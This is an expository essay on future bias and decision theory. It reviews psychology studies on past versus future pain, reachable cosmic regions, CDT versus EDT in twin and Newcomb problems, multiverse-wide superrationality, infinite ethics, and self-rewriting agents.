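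The survey compared one future shock with either one past shock or a hundred, but nothing in between. Lee and colleagues tested a smaller difference in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (2020). According to a summary in *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, most of the adults and children they asked were future-biased when the past and future experiences were equal. But when there were two past experiences and only one future one, most of the children and about half of the adults preferred less pain or more pleasure overall. Those adults must have counted past experiences at least about half as much as future ones.

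In *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, Preston Greene and colleagues found a much stronger bias about unpleasant events. People in their study preferred a past unpleasant event to a future one even when the past event was ten times as bad, which implies that they gave it less than 1/10 the weight of a future event. They were less biased about pleasures, preferring a future pleasure to a past one twice as great but not to one ten times as great, so their weight on past pleasure was between 1/10 and 1/2.

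Memory may explain part of the disagreement. Greene's participants read that they could not currently remember the past event, while Lee's study left this open. Someone who expects to remember a painful operation has a reason to prefer a shorter one in the future to a longer one in the past, because the memories will be unpleasant too. In 2022 Lee and colleagues tested this with an invented illness, Denboravirus. Patients had either ten very painful injections while they were ill or one after they recovered. Adults who would never remember the illness tended to hope they had already had the ten injections. When the memories were going to return, people were split, and most of those who preferred the single injection explained that one painful event was better than having to remember ten.

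*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* replaced the injections with medicines that tasted good or bad, in four experiments with 3,205 people after exclusions. With the unpleasant medicine, between 45 and 62 per cent of people, depending on the version, hoped they had already taken ten doses rather than having one still to take. With the pleasant one, only 14 to 29 per cent preferred one future dose to ten past ones. Permanent forgetting made a clear difference in only one comparison, in which 57 per cent preferred the ten unpleasant past doses if they would never remember them, compared with 45 per cent if they would remember them.

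When the taste was pleasant, about half the participants had no preference, which the paper calls being "time-neutral". But a person who is temporally neutral in the sense used so far would prefer ten past pleasures to one future pleasure, since ten are better than one. To be indifferent, she would have to give past pleasures exactly one-tenth the weight of future ones, or not care how medicine tastes. These answers are therefore poor evidence that people are temporally neutral about pleasure, though they show that few people strongly favour future pleasures of this kind.

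### Paying for past and future events

In 2008 the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published *A Wrinkle in Time*, a series of studies of how much compensation people thought fair for past and future events. Fernandes (2018) gives the main figures in *Is the future more valuable than the past?* On average, people thought they should receive $125.04 for five hours of data entry a month in the future, but $62.20 for the same work a month in the past. They thought a neighbour should give them wine costing 71 per cent more for help with a future move than for help with a past one. They also awarded an accident victim 42 per cent more for future suffering than for past suffering.

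Later accounts disagree about whether this difference extends to other people's experiences. It appeared for the accident victim but not for a stranger's data entry, which people valued about equally whether it was past or future. In another of the studies, people chose wine that was 37 per cent more expensive to thank a friend for the future use of a holiday home than for its past use. Some discussions count this as a case about someone else because the friend gets the wine, but the holiday was the participant's own, so the accident is better evidence that the difference can extend to others.

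People may also set a higher price on future work for reasons other than future bias. They can still refuse the work, and it might turn out to be worse than they expect. The difference between past and future prices disappeared when the same person judged both a past and a future event. *A Wrinkle in Time* takes this to mean that people themselves considered the difference irrational.

In *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry* (2022), El Habibi, Chan and colleagues closely repeated two of the 2008 studies, including the one that compared people's own work with a stranger's. They did not find the difference in monetary value.

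Caruso returned to the question with the philosophers Latham and Miller in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, which tested whether people treat strangers differently because they find strangers' experiences harder to imagine. Some participants imagined a scene in detail and wrote it down, while others did simple sums. Both groups then said what they, a friend or a stranger should be paid for data entry. People did not value future work significantly more than past work in any of the three cases, and imagining the scene did not produce the expected difference.

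The same paper describes an experiment on future bias itself, with 834 people after 673 were excluded. In the story, an implanted device releases a drug that causes a day of pain or a day of pleasure. People said whether they would prefer the drug to have been released two days ago or in two days' time. Their answers did not differ reliably according to whether they were asked about themselves, a friend or a stranger. Only 34 per cent of answers were future-biased, and 29 per cent showed the opposite preference. Among people who had only done sums and were asked about their own pain, about half preferred it to be in the past and a quarter in the future. The bias may be less widespread than other surveys suggest, or some people may have found the story confusing.

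Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton used simpler stories about a person's favourite or most disliked meal. Caruso and colleagues report that people in these studies were future-biased about their own meals and also about those of another named person.

Greene and the same three colleagues also asked about events that matter to people without being pleasant or painful experiences, such as receiving an award for community service or having embarrassing photographs released. Hare had predicted that he would not care whether his wife's infidelity was in the past or the future, though he would rather it never happened. *Future bias in action* reports that the study found no majority was future-biased about such events, but Caruso and colleagues report that it found people were future-biased about them, though less than about pleasures and pains. Both could be true if a substantial minority showed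 the bias.

### Beliefs and feelings about time

If influence explains only part of future bias, a belief that time passes might explain some of the rest. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* describes a test of this idea on 694 people, of whom 261 passed the checks. Participants imagined being an astronaut who had discovered either that time really passes or that it does not. The astronaut's food dispenser would produce a favourite or a hated meal once during the voyage, and the astronaut woke one morning unable to remember whether it already had.

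When time passed in the story, 80 per cent of people preferred the good meal to be in the future or the bad one in the past, compared with 64 per cent when time did not pass. But whether people believed the real universe was like the one in the story made no detectable difference to these preferences, although it should have if such beliefs caused the bias.

The story in which time passed described events as "growing ever closer" and "receding", and these words may have changed how people felt without changing what they believed. The test also had limited power to detect an effect of belief, because it divided only 261 people by both story and belief. Its result makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

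Another explanation is that people often feel more strongly about an event when they look forward to it than when they look back on it. *A Wrinkle in Time* found that this partly accounted for the higher value people put on future events. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory that future events attract more attention and emotion because they seem more controllable, less certain and closer. If this theory is right, influence is one of several reasons people care more about the future, and some bias would remain even if they could affect the past.

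The evidence for the difference in feeling is mixed. In 2025, Chin and Feldman published a replication of an influential study by Leaf Van Boven and Laurence Ashworth. They found the difference again for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving Day and holidays, according to FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Studies of children raise a further difficulty, because future bias about pain seems to appear before two of its supposed causes. Lee and colleagues found that children as young as four preferred pain to be in the past. Burns and colleagues found that children had stronger feelings about the future only from the age of six or seven, and placed a higher value on future events only from nine or ten. However, the tests for feelings and values may have been harder for young children, which could explain the later ages.

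Perhaps people prefer past pain because they want to avoid dreading it. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tested this by encouraging some people to think about the medicine's taste and discouraging others, but those encouraged were not more future-biased. The manipulation may have been too weak, since people can easily imagine a horrible taste without being asked.

Christoph Hoerl suggests that future bias may be more than one attitude. Some answers may come from valuing past events less, and others from relief that something unpleasant is over. Relief has no obvious counterpart for pleasures, which would help explain why the bias is usually stronger for pain.

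### What this says about rationality

Latham and colleagues think their result suggests that future bias is at least partly a response to reasons. People cared more about the past when they could affect it, whereas a mere taste, such as preferring one flavour to another, would not change in this way. The researchers do not claim that this shows the bias is rational. People can respond to things that are not good reasons, as when a juror's verdicts vary with the defendant's accent. Someone who can prevent past pain has an obvious reason to take it into account, but this does not mean she has a reason to care less about it when she cannot prevent it.

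Knowing what causes a preference can still help us assess it. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* gives the example of someone who sleeps with garlic around her neck because she thinks a vampire will bite her. Her preference for garlic is only as reasonable as her belief in the vampire. But if someone prefers apples because a scary childhood story left her afraid of bananas, few people would call her irrational. The causes of future bias matter much more if it depends on a belief, as the preference for garlic does, than if it resembles the preference for apples.

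A preference that seems future-biased may not be, depending on its cause. A patient who hoped her operation was over only to avoid a day of dread would be trying to minimise her total suffering, and a temporally neutral person could agree with her. Since the experiments found little sign that dread or memory explains most of the bias, this defence probably covers only some cases.

The surveys have also weakened an argument against future bias. Several philosophers, including David Brink and Dougherty, took the 2008 finding about strangers' work as evidence that the bias is arbitrary, because people seemed to have it only about their own experiences. That finding failed to replicate, and Greene and his colleagues found that people were future-biased about others too.

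Most people also seem to approve of future bias when the totals are equal and they cannot influence the past. In that case, 84 per cent thought it better to have all the shocks in the past, and only 12 per cent thought neither schedule better. This agreement supports future bias only as far as common intuitions are a guide to what is rational, and it did not extend to refusing one future shock when that meant a hundred past ones. People who would still refuse cannot justify it by saying that the past is beyond their influence, because in the story they can affect it.

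## Outcomes with no causal link to the agent

Besides the past, people cannot causally affect most of the universe, because it is too far away for anything done on Earth ever to reach it. The lives of any people or other intelligent beings there may still matter to a choice made here if an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere.

### How much can be reached from Earth

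In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) examines the causal limits on what people could ever observe or affect. These limits exist because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. A signal sent from Earth can travel no faster than light, while the expansion keeps adding to the distance it has to cover.

If the expansion of the universe continues as cosmologists expect, distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, a signal will then travel half as far in each such period as in the one before. The total distance it covers therefore approaches a limit, however long it travels, just as the sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on approaches 1.

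Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe and distinguishes it from three larger regions. Under the standard cosmological model, their sizes are roughly as follows.

| Region | What it contains | Present radius, in billions of light years |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable | Places that a signal leaving Earth now could reach | 16.5 |
| Observable | Places whose light has already had time to reach Earth | 46.4 |
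| Eventually observable | Places whose light will have reached Earth if we wait for ever | 62.9 |
| Ultimately observable | Places that travellers leaving Earth now could ever see | 79.4 |

The affectable region has about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable one. It is also shrinking, because a signal that leaves a year later will reach about one light year less far. Nobody knows how much lies beyond the largest of these regions. Space may be infinite, in which case the affectable part is a vanishingly small fraction of it.

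An astronomer can see a galaxy that is now 30 billion light years away, but only as it was long ago. What happened there then affects what she does tonight. Anything happening there now has no causal link to her, since light leaving the galaxy today will never reach Earth and no signal she sends will ever reach the galaxy.

Under orthodox CDT with additive values, the weight an agent gives to events she cannot causally affect cancels out when she compares her options. Under EDT, that weight matters only if her choice is evidence about those events, and it is hard to see how it could be unless someone where they occur decides in much the same way she does.

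### Two identical programs

The clearest case of such a connection is a version of the twins' prisoner's dilemma played by two computer programs. Suppose an AI system is deterministic, so its code and inputs determine everything it does. Its owners make an exact copy, move it far away and give both programs the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Each has the goal of getting as much money as possible for itself, regardless of how much the other gets. No signal can pass between them before both have chosen.

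CDT recommends taking the $1,000, since doing so makes each program $1,000 richer whatever the other does. But unless a computer malfunctions, both will make the same choice and get either a million dollars each or a thousand dollars each, so EDT recommends sending the money.

Some people find this case more convincing than Newcomb's problem because it involves no predictor who rewards a strange way of choosing. If each program had a whiteboard, both would write the same thing, and neither could make the boards differ even for a large reward. Defenders of EDT conclude that each program has something close to control over what its copy does, even though neither causally influences the other.

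The case is meant to show that an agent can have a reason to act for the sake of something it does not cause, but an agent has that reason only if it cares about the outcome. The $1 million a program receives is an outcome it does not causally affect, because the money comes from its copy's choice. Suppose the program gives such outcomes a weight of w and both programs act alike. Under EDT, sending is then worth 1,000,000w and taking is worth 1,000, so the program should send the money if w is above 0.001 and take the $1,000 if w is lower.

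EDT can recommend sending even if the copies are imperfect. Suppose they make the same choice with probability p. Sending is then worth 1,000,000wp and taking is worth 1,000,000w(1 − p) + 1,000, so EDT recommends sending when w(2p − 1) is above 0.001. If w is 1, this holds for any p above 50.05 per cent.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will reply that each program still chooses only its own action, and that programs that send the money do well because their copies send it too, not because they send it themselves.

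Defenders of EDT object that one program cannot take the money while its copy sends it. But on Lewis's account, if one program had chosen differently, a small violation of the laws of nature would have changed its choice without changing its copy's. Under Kment's rule, by contrast, a program that is certain its code and inputs determine its choice should presumably send the money.

In an altruistic version, each program can save one stranger nearby but cannot causally affect the strangers near its copies. If a program has n exact copies and gives weight w to each life it cannot causally affect, then under EDT saving the stranger is worth 1 + nw lives. With a million copies, even a weight of 0.001 brings the total to 1,001 lives, 1,000 of which come from the strangers near its copies. Under CDT, saving the stranger is worth one life more than doing nothing, whatever n and w are.

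### Cooperating with distant civilizations

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people can have a reason to help civilizations they will never meet. Nobody on Earth knows of an exact copy of themselves in another galaxy, but in his view much looser similarities can be enough. He uses "multiverse" for any world large enough to contain many agents, including a single infinite space.

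In a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people who think alike about such problems each receive a letter. Each can either give $2 to each of the others or take $5, and they cannot communicate. If they all take the money, they get $5 each, but if they all give, they get $38 each. Each person is $5 better off taking, whatever the others do. But if she expects them to reason as she does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

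Oesterheld's argument extends it to the universe at large:

1. The universe is probably big enough to contain many other civilizations, and some of their members think about problems like this one in much the same way as some people here do.
2. If an agent here decides to help others, that is evidence that those distant agents will decide to help others too.
3. Agents who make decisions in similar ways can still want very different things, because the same way of choosing can serve almost any goal.
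4. They can therefore sometimes do a lot for one another's goals at little cost to their own.
5. So an agent who helps to achieve goals she does not share should expect more help for her own goals in places she cannot reach.

The argument requires both the agent and the distant civilization to care about what happens far away from them. Nothing people do on Earth can benefit a distant civilization unless its members care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who are fascinated by decision theory but care only about other Namuhs, so people could do nothing for them. The agent here must also care about what happens elsewhere, since the help she expects will be given there. Otherwise, she has helped strangers and got nothing she wants in return.

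In one of his examples, someone cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left in her part of the universe. She can either do one more unit of good by her own standards or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents with other goals. Somewhere else, an art lover whose world is already full of interesting things could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, each has reason to help the other's cause.

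The agents do not have to be able to help each other directly. The suffering reducer may help an agent who can do nothing for her and receive help from another she cannot help. Under EDT, her reason to help depends on whether her decision is evidence that agents who could help her will do so.

Oesterheld estimates how much weight an agent should give others' goals by supposing that n agents make perfectly correlated decisions. Each can produce either b units for her own goals or B units for each of k agents chosen at random. If all n agents help others, each has a k/n chance of benefiting from each decision and should expect n × (k/n) × B = kB units. Helping is therefore better when kB is greater than b, so no agent gives priority to her own goals.

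This assumes that each agent cares fully about what happens elsewhere. If an agent instead gives outcomes elsewhere a weight of w, and almost all the help she can expect is far away, she should help when wkB is greater than b. The suffering reducer, who can give 100 units to one other agent instead of producing one unit for herself, should help only if w is above 0.01.

### A small correlation with many agents

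Perfect correlation is unrealistic. Suppose instead that helping costs an agent 1 unit by her own standards and raises by 0.01 the chance that each of 1,000 distant agents will give 0.5 units to her goals. Under EDT the expected gain is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × w = 5w

She should help if 5w is greater than 1, that is, if w is above 0.2. If she cares only about her own surroundings, w is 0, and by helping she would lose a unit and gain nothing she values. A follower of causal decision theory should refuse whatever the value of w, because helping does not cause the distant agents to do anything.

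With a million distant agents instead of a thousand, the gain would be 5,000w, so a weight above 0.0002 would be enough. But this calculation leaves out distant agents who share her goals. Her decision is also evidence about what they do, and when they help others, they do less for the goals they share with her. A very small concern for distant places may therefore not be enough, even in a very large universe.

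Suppose 100 of these agents each face the same choice, her helping makes each of them 0.02 more likely to help, and each one that helps sets her goals back by 1 unit. The expected distant loss is then 2 units, so her net gain from helping is 5w − 2w − 1, which is positive only if w is above 1/3. With 300 agents, the distant loss is 6w, which is more than the distant gain of 5w, so she should not help at any weight.

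Adding more distant agents of both kinds in the same proportion does not change which of the two distant amounts is larger. It only makes the 1 unit she gives up at home less important. In a very large universe, the exact value of w therefore matters little as long as it is above zero. Her decision depends mainly on how strongly her choice is correlated with the choices of agents who have other goals, compared with those who share hers.

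### Local values and values that cover the universe

A person may have some values that cover the whole universe and others that are purely local. She may think suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs, and also want to protect the coastline where she grew up. One way to tell these values apart is to ask whether a large enough difference far away would matter more to her than anything she could change nearby. A difference in suffering might, but a difference to coastlines would not, because an identical coastline in another galaxy is no substitute for the one she grew up on.

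No single value of w describes such a person, because she might give distant suffering a weight of 1 and distant coastlines a weight of 0. If Oesterheld's argument persuades her, it makes sense for her to help distant agents with money she would have spent on reducing suffering. Helping them with money she would have spent on protecting a nearby coastline would not benefit any coastline she cares about.

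People may care little about outcomes they cannot causally affect. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give only small amounts to charity, and usually prefer local causes even when money would do more good abroad. He infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near. People may also want different things for those near them than for those far away. For example, he expects that many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it.

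This evidence concerns distances on Earth and is hard to turn into a weight for outcomes in other galaxies. Someone who gives little to a foreign charity may doubt that the money will reach anyone, or may prefer to spend it on herself. But there is little evidence that people's concern extends to places no signal can reach. A person with a weight of 0.1 would refuse the offer in the first example above.

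Some concern for distant places is not additive either. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who wants a proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and does not care about duplicates. For her, a thousand distant agents each supplying one would be no better than a single agent doing so.

### When the agent is unsure which theory is right

Many philosophers think CDT is correct, and if it is, the argument for cooperation has narrower appeal. Oesterheld cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem and 20 per cent favoured the other answer.

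Oesterheld thinks a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) has some reason to cooperate with copies of herself that do not yet exist. If someone is going to copy her tonight, resolving now to cooperate tomorrow will cause the copies to cooperate too. She has no such reason to cooperate with civilizations that developed independently, because her resolutions do not affect them. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of everyone. Oesterheld suggests that in that case a follower of CDT would cooperate with very many agents, though only with those who branch off after she resolves to do so.

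William MacAskill and four co-authors, including Oesterheld, give a more general argument in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021). They think an altruist who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should hedge, giving a theory more influence when more is at stake under it. If many distant agents make decisions as she does, far more is at stake under EDT than under CDT, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about their choices. She should therefore often follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is more likely to be right.

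For example, suppose she gives EDT a probability of 10 per cent and again considers the offer in which helping means giving up 1 unit, leaving aside distant agents who share her goals. She loses that unit under both theories, but the gain of 5w counts only if EDT is right. Helping is therefore worth 0.1 × 5w − 1, which is negative even when w is 1. With 10,000 distant agents instead of 1,000, it is worth 0.1 × 50w − 1 = 5w − 1, so she should help if w is above 0.2.

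This calculation multiplies the agent's probability for EDT by her weight on distant outcomes, so a larger population can make up for a low value of either. No population is large enough to make up for a weight of zero, which is why the argument is aimed at altruists. Someone who cares only about her own income gains nothing extra under EDT when a million similar people elsewhere also get rich.

A follower of CDT might object that the stakes under the two theories can't be compared on a common scale, and that large numbers sway the method too easily. With a billion distant agents, the gain is 5,000,000w, so an altruist with full concern for distant places would help even if she gave EDT only a one-in-a-million probability of being right. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the method rather than follow it.

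### Weak correlations and unknown values

Even if evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct, one may doubt that a person's decision is evidence about what anyone in a distant civilization does. Oesterheld replies that even a tiny correlation is enough if there are enough agents. If a person's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

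He denies that this is a gamble on a remote chance of a huge reward. Someone who draws many balls from a box, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, will almost certainly get some blue ones. Likewise, if the distant agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, some additional help is almost certain.

This holds only if she is right about the correlation. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her helping makes each agent 10 percentage points more likely to help, and a 90 per cent chance that it makes no difference. On average, her helping makes each agent 1 percentage point more likely to help, but she will probably get nothing, however many agents there are. Having many agents reduces the risk of bad luck with individual agents, but not the risk that she is wrong about the correlation, because that mistake would apply to all of them.

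The correlation could also be negative, in which case an agent's helping would be evidence that distant agents are less likely to help. Oesterheld considers this unlikely, and shows that negative correlations have a limit. If one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, then the first and third always do the same. In general, if cooperating counts as 1 and not cooperating as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large.

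Distance helps preserve the correlation between an agent's choice and the choices of others. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker tells a participant in the donation game that 18 of the other 19 have decided to take the money. If she trusts him, she can no longer infer much about their choices from her own, and she has no reason to give. She is often in this position with people on Earth, because she can observe them or knows a good deal about how they behave, but she will never receive such information about a civilization beyond the observable universe.

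The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper on what he calls multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), raises a further problem in a follow-up, *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. Distant agents differ in their resources, in how common their values are and in how much they know about one another, so they may not face the same decision. The follow-up suggests that the agents can still be alike at a more abstract level, where each chooses a general rule for cooperating. The same rule could then lead them to act differently in different circumstances.

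But a person can easily choose a rule that happens to favour her. Suppose most civilizations want roughly what she wants. She may decide to support only popular values and ignore unusual ones. If she expects agents with unusual values to adopt the same rule, she is probably wrong, since it suits her and not them. CLR calls this kind of mistake "superrationalizing". She would not get the help she expected from those agents, even if their decisions are correlated with hers at some level.

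She also has to know what distant agents want. Human values are complicated, and a future that left out one important part, such as the dislike of endless repetition, might be worth much less to people. An attempt to help an alien civilization could fail for similar reasons. Oesterheld replies that she need not benefit any particular civilization, because if civilizations' values overlap, a slightly mistaken attempt to help one may benefit another. She could improve her guesses by studying how evolution and culture shape values, or leave the details to better-informed descendants.

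A critic might say that an agent should pursue her own values because they are the only ones she can be sure anyone holds. Oesterheld answers that she doesn't know how common her own values are elsewhere either. On Earth, other values are about as common as hers, and she has no reason to think the rest of the universe is more like her than like her neighbours. This answers the critic's objection, but it is less effective against the worry that she cannot tell which of her actions would help anyone else.

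### Infinite worlds

Concern for distant places can matter more to a choice if the universe is very large, but if the universe is infinite, choice can seem pointless. Suppose infinitely many people have good lives, each adding at least some fixed amount of value. The total is infinite, and saving one more life leaves it infinite. If infinitely many people also have bad lives, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Nick Bostrom uses the term "infinitarian paralysis" for the threat that theories that add up value in this way would make every action equally good.

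The earlier proof that w cancels out under CDT does not prevent this, because it subtracts the same unaffected term from the value of each option, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Lowering the weight doesn't help unless it is lowered to exactly zero, since a thousandth of infinity is still infinity. At zero, the agent counts only what her action causes, and if that is finite she can compare her options as before.

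Bostrom discusses an approach on which an agent judges her actions by the changes they cause and not by the value of the whole world. She may still care about the things she cannot change. She could compare two actions place by place and add up the differences in value. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the difference is zero wherever she has no influence, so she would make the same decisions whether she gave outcomes there a weight of 1 or 0.

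One difficulty is that her effects may not be finite. If the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate, anything that starts on Earth can reach only a limited number of galaxies. But current physics could be wrong about this, or a civilization might find a way to last forever. If she gives an infinitely good effect any probability above zero, the expected value of her action is infinite again. She could choose the action most likely to have an infinitely good effect, but then she would sacrifice millions of lives to make that effect even slightly more likely. Bostrom calls this problem "fanaticism".

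The approach also works less well for a follower of EDT. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many agents who choose as she does, so her choice could be evidence about an infinite amount of value even if she causes only a finite part of it. Bostrom calls this possibility "class action". If she adds up differences place by place, she may find infinitely many gains from agents who help her and infinitely many losses from agents who share her goals and help others. She could then no longer decide by comparing 5w with 2w, as she did in a finite universe, because both amounts would be infinite. Oesterheld is unsure whether correlated choices make infinite ethics harder or suggest a solution, but he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case.

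A follower of EDT could avoid these infinities by giving no weight to anything she does not cause. She would then have no reason to cooperate with distant civilizations or to hope that they fare well. Someone who became an altruist because she thought suffering was equally bad everywhere would find this hard to accept. Two altruists in different galaxies who each gave no weight to what she could not affect would disagree about which of two worlds was better, even if they knew the same facts, because each would count only the part she could reach.

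## Whether the scope of concern should move with the moment of choice

An agent that makes many choices needs a scope of concern that works for all of them. Suppose a machine started running a greenhouse in January and must make a decision in March. It might care equally about the whole of history, about everything since January, or only about what its March decision can causally influence. The last scope moves with each choice, because by April the machine can no longer affect what happened in March.

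### Three scopes, one choice

Suppose the greenhouse produced 50 units of value before January and 30 between January and March. It will produce another 20 if the machine waters the plants in the morning and another 12 if it waters them in the evening.

| What the machine counts | Morning | Evening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of history | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Everything since January | 50 | 42 | 8 |
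| Only what the choice can influence | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Under orthodox CDT with additive values, the three scopes always agree in this way. The things the choice can influence normally happen after it, and therefore after January, so every scope includes them. The scopes differ only over things the choice cannot influence, and these don't affect the comparison, for the same reason that the weight w doesn't.

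Dropping past days from the scope also leaves the best plan unchanged. The plan that is best on Monday is still best on Wednesday, because nothing the machine does next can change the two days that were dropped. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes agents that add up, at each step, the utility they expect from then until a fixed final date. Moving the start of this sum forward does no harm, but moving the end date can make an agent change its plan. Suppose an agent only ever counts today and tomorrow. On Monday it plans to take 1 unit of value on Tuesday, ignoring the 10 units it could have on Wednesday if it spent Tuesday preparing. On Tuesday it counts Wednesday's 10 units, so it prepares instead. Anything it spent on Monday to help with the original plan is wasted.

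The scopes can lead to different choices if the agent follows EDT. The Predictors gave fewer past shocks to people they expected to accept one more. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, accepting is evidence of 98 fewer past shocks. An agent that cares about all of history therefore accepts, while one that cares only about what it can influence refuses. An agent that counts from its activation accepts if the past shocks came after that date and refuses if they came before. For the choices to differ, the agent must also be unsure how many shocks it has had. The agents that Everitt and his co-authors describe know what they have received so far, so their choices give them no evidence about it.

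When values are not additive, different scopes can favor different choices even under CDT. Suppose a scheduling program's goal is for two hospital wards to have received equal hours of nursing. Ward A received 10 hours more than ward B before the program was activated, and ward B has received 4 hours more than ward A since. The program has one more hour to assign. If it counts all of history, ward A is 6 hours ahead, so the hour should go to ward B. If it counts only the time since its activation, ward B is 4 hours ahead, so the hour should go to ward A. If it counts only the hour it is about to assign, the two choices are equally good.

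Backward causation would also make the scopes differ. If the Predictors could travel in time, an agent that counted only outcomes after its activation would ignore any shocks it had received earlier because of its own choice.

### Numb or powerless

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, argues that CDT is wrong because an agent can have a kind of control over things it does not cause, such as the choice of an identical program far away. In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that we could describe a CDT agent as not caring about events outside its future, rather than as unable to control them. As time passes, more and more events leave its future, and it becomes "numb" to them. On this view, the greenhouse machine steadily loses parts of its values, and by December it no longer cares about most of the year.

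But the machine may care as much as ever about outcomes it can no longer affect, just as a retired surgeon can care about a former patient she will never treat again. The formulas for CDT are compatible with both this reading and the reading that the machine cares less. Skyrms's version assigns utilities to complete descriptions of the world, including the parts the agent cannot influence. Everitt and his co-authors say that their agent cares about the sum of utilities over its whole lifetime, but the sum it calculates covers only the time it has left.

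Ordinary choices cannot show whether an agent has stopped caring about the past or still cares but cannot affect it, because the agent would choose the same way in either case. Offering it a small chance of influencing the past would not settle the question either. An agent that still cared would take the chance if the stakes were high enough, but so would one that cares only about what it can influence, because the past would now be something it might influence. The test would only expose an agent that ignored the past because of its date.

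An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem even though it cares about the million dollars, so numbness cannot explain everything it does. Nesov's description is more plausible when the agent cannot causally affect the valuable thing itself, as with the past shocks.

With an artificial agent, unlike a person, we could replace CDT with EDT, leave its utilities unchanged, and have the Predictors offer it the extra shock. If it accepted, it must have cared about past shocks all along, and if it refused, its utilities gave them little or no weight. If the program contained an explicit utility function, we could just read it. Otherwise we might have to ask the agent how it felt about the past, and its answer might reflect only how its designers had trained it to talk.

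### Rewriting before and after a prediction

An agent that follows CDT can foresee that it will later make a choice it would now like to prevent. Suppose that on Monday an agent learns it will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time will examine its program on Tuesday. If the agent remains as it is, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, it can expect $990,000. CDT recommends the rewrite because it would cause the predictor to expect one box.

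By Wednesday morning the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty. If the agent rewrote itself then, the only effect would be to make it leave $1,000 behind, so under CDT it should not.

Everitt and his co-authors describe a version in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine is larger than the $1,000 in the second box, so an agent that has signed will take only one. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, signing before the prediction gives the agent an expected $690,000, compared with $11,000 if it doesn't sign. Signing after the prediction would cost it $301,000, which is the price of the contract plus the $1,000 it leaves behind. An agent that follows EDT never needs the contract, because it would take one box anyway.

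The rewritten agent draws an odd distinction between equally accurate predictors. Suppose it rewrote itself at noon on Tuesday, and one predictor examined it at eleven that morning and another at one in the afternoon. Both are right 99 per cent of the time. The morning predictor foresaw the rewrite, and the afternoon predictor knew about it. On Friday, the agent takes one box from the afternoon predictor and both from the morning predictor, because at noon it could still influence the afternoon prediction but not the morning one. It would have taken both boxes from the afternoon predictor too if she had worked from a copy of its program made at eleven.

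Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, dxu, notes that people call such a successor "Son-of-CDT" and objects that it still ignores correlations from before the rewrite. Nesov adds that the rewrite stops the agent from losing more of its values but does not restore those it has already lost. In effect, the agent's scope of concern now starts at noon on Tuesday and no longer moves with each choice.

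Critics find this arbitrary. The two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same amounts of money. They differ only in whether they examined the agent before or after it happened to think of rewriting itself. If it had thought of this before either examination, it would have taken one box from each. Some predictions are also made before the agent could rewrite itself. Carlsmith imagines a great-grandfather who predicted his descendant's choice, left two boxes in the attic and died long ago. Even if he was right only 80 per cent of the time, under EDT taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But Carlsmith admits that he feels drawn to taking both in this case. It seems strange to leave $1,000 in the attic because of a prediction made by someone who died long ago.

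*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, criticizes how CDT compares options. One way to apply CDT is to draw a graph of causes and effects, set the agent's action to each option in turn, and trace its effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider this method unsatisfactory even when the graph models the world well. The graph may have an arrow from the agent's program to a prediction of its action, but it has none from the action to the prediction, so the method ignores the connection between those two.

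A follower of CDT can answer that the date matters for an ordinary reason and is not arbitrary. A vaccine, for example, works if people get it before they are exposed to a disease but may do nothing if they get it afterwards. Carlsmith sets out two further replies. The first is that predictors like these give better options to agents who will choose irrationally. Someone who takes both boxes usually has a choice between nothing and $1,000 and takes the $1,000, while someone who takes one box usually has a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum. The second is that almost any change can be worth making if somebody pays enough for it. If a predictor offered millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be rational to acquire that belief even though it would still be false.

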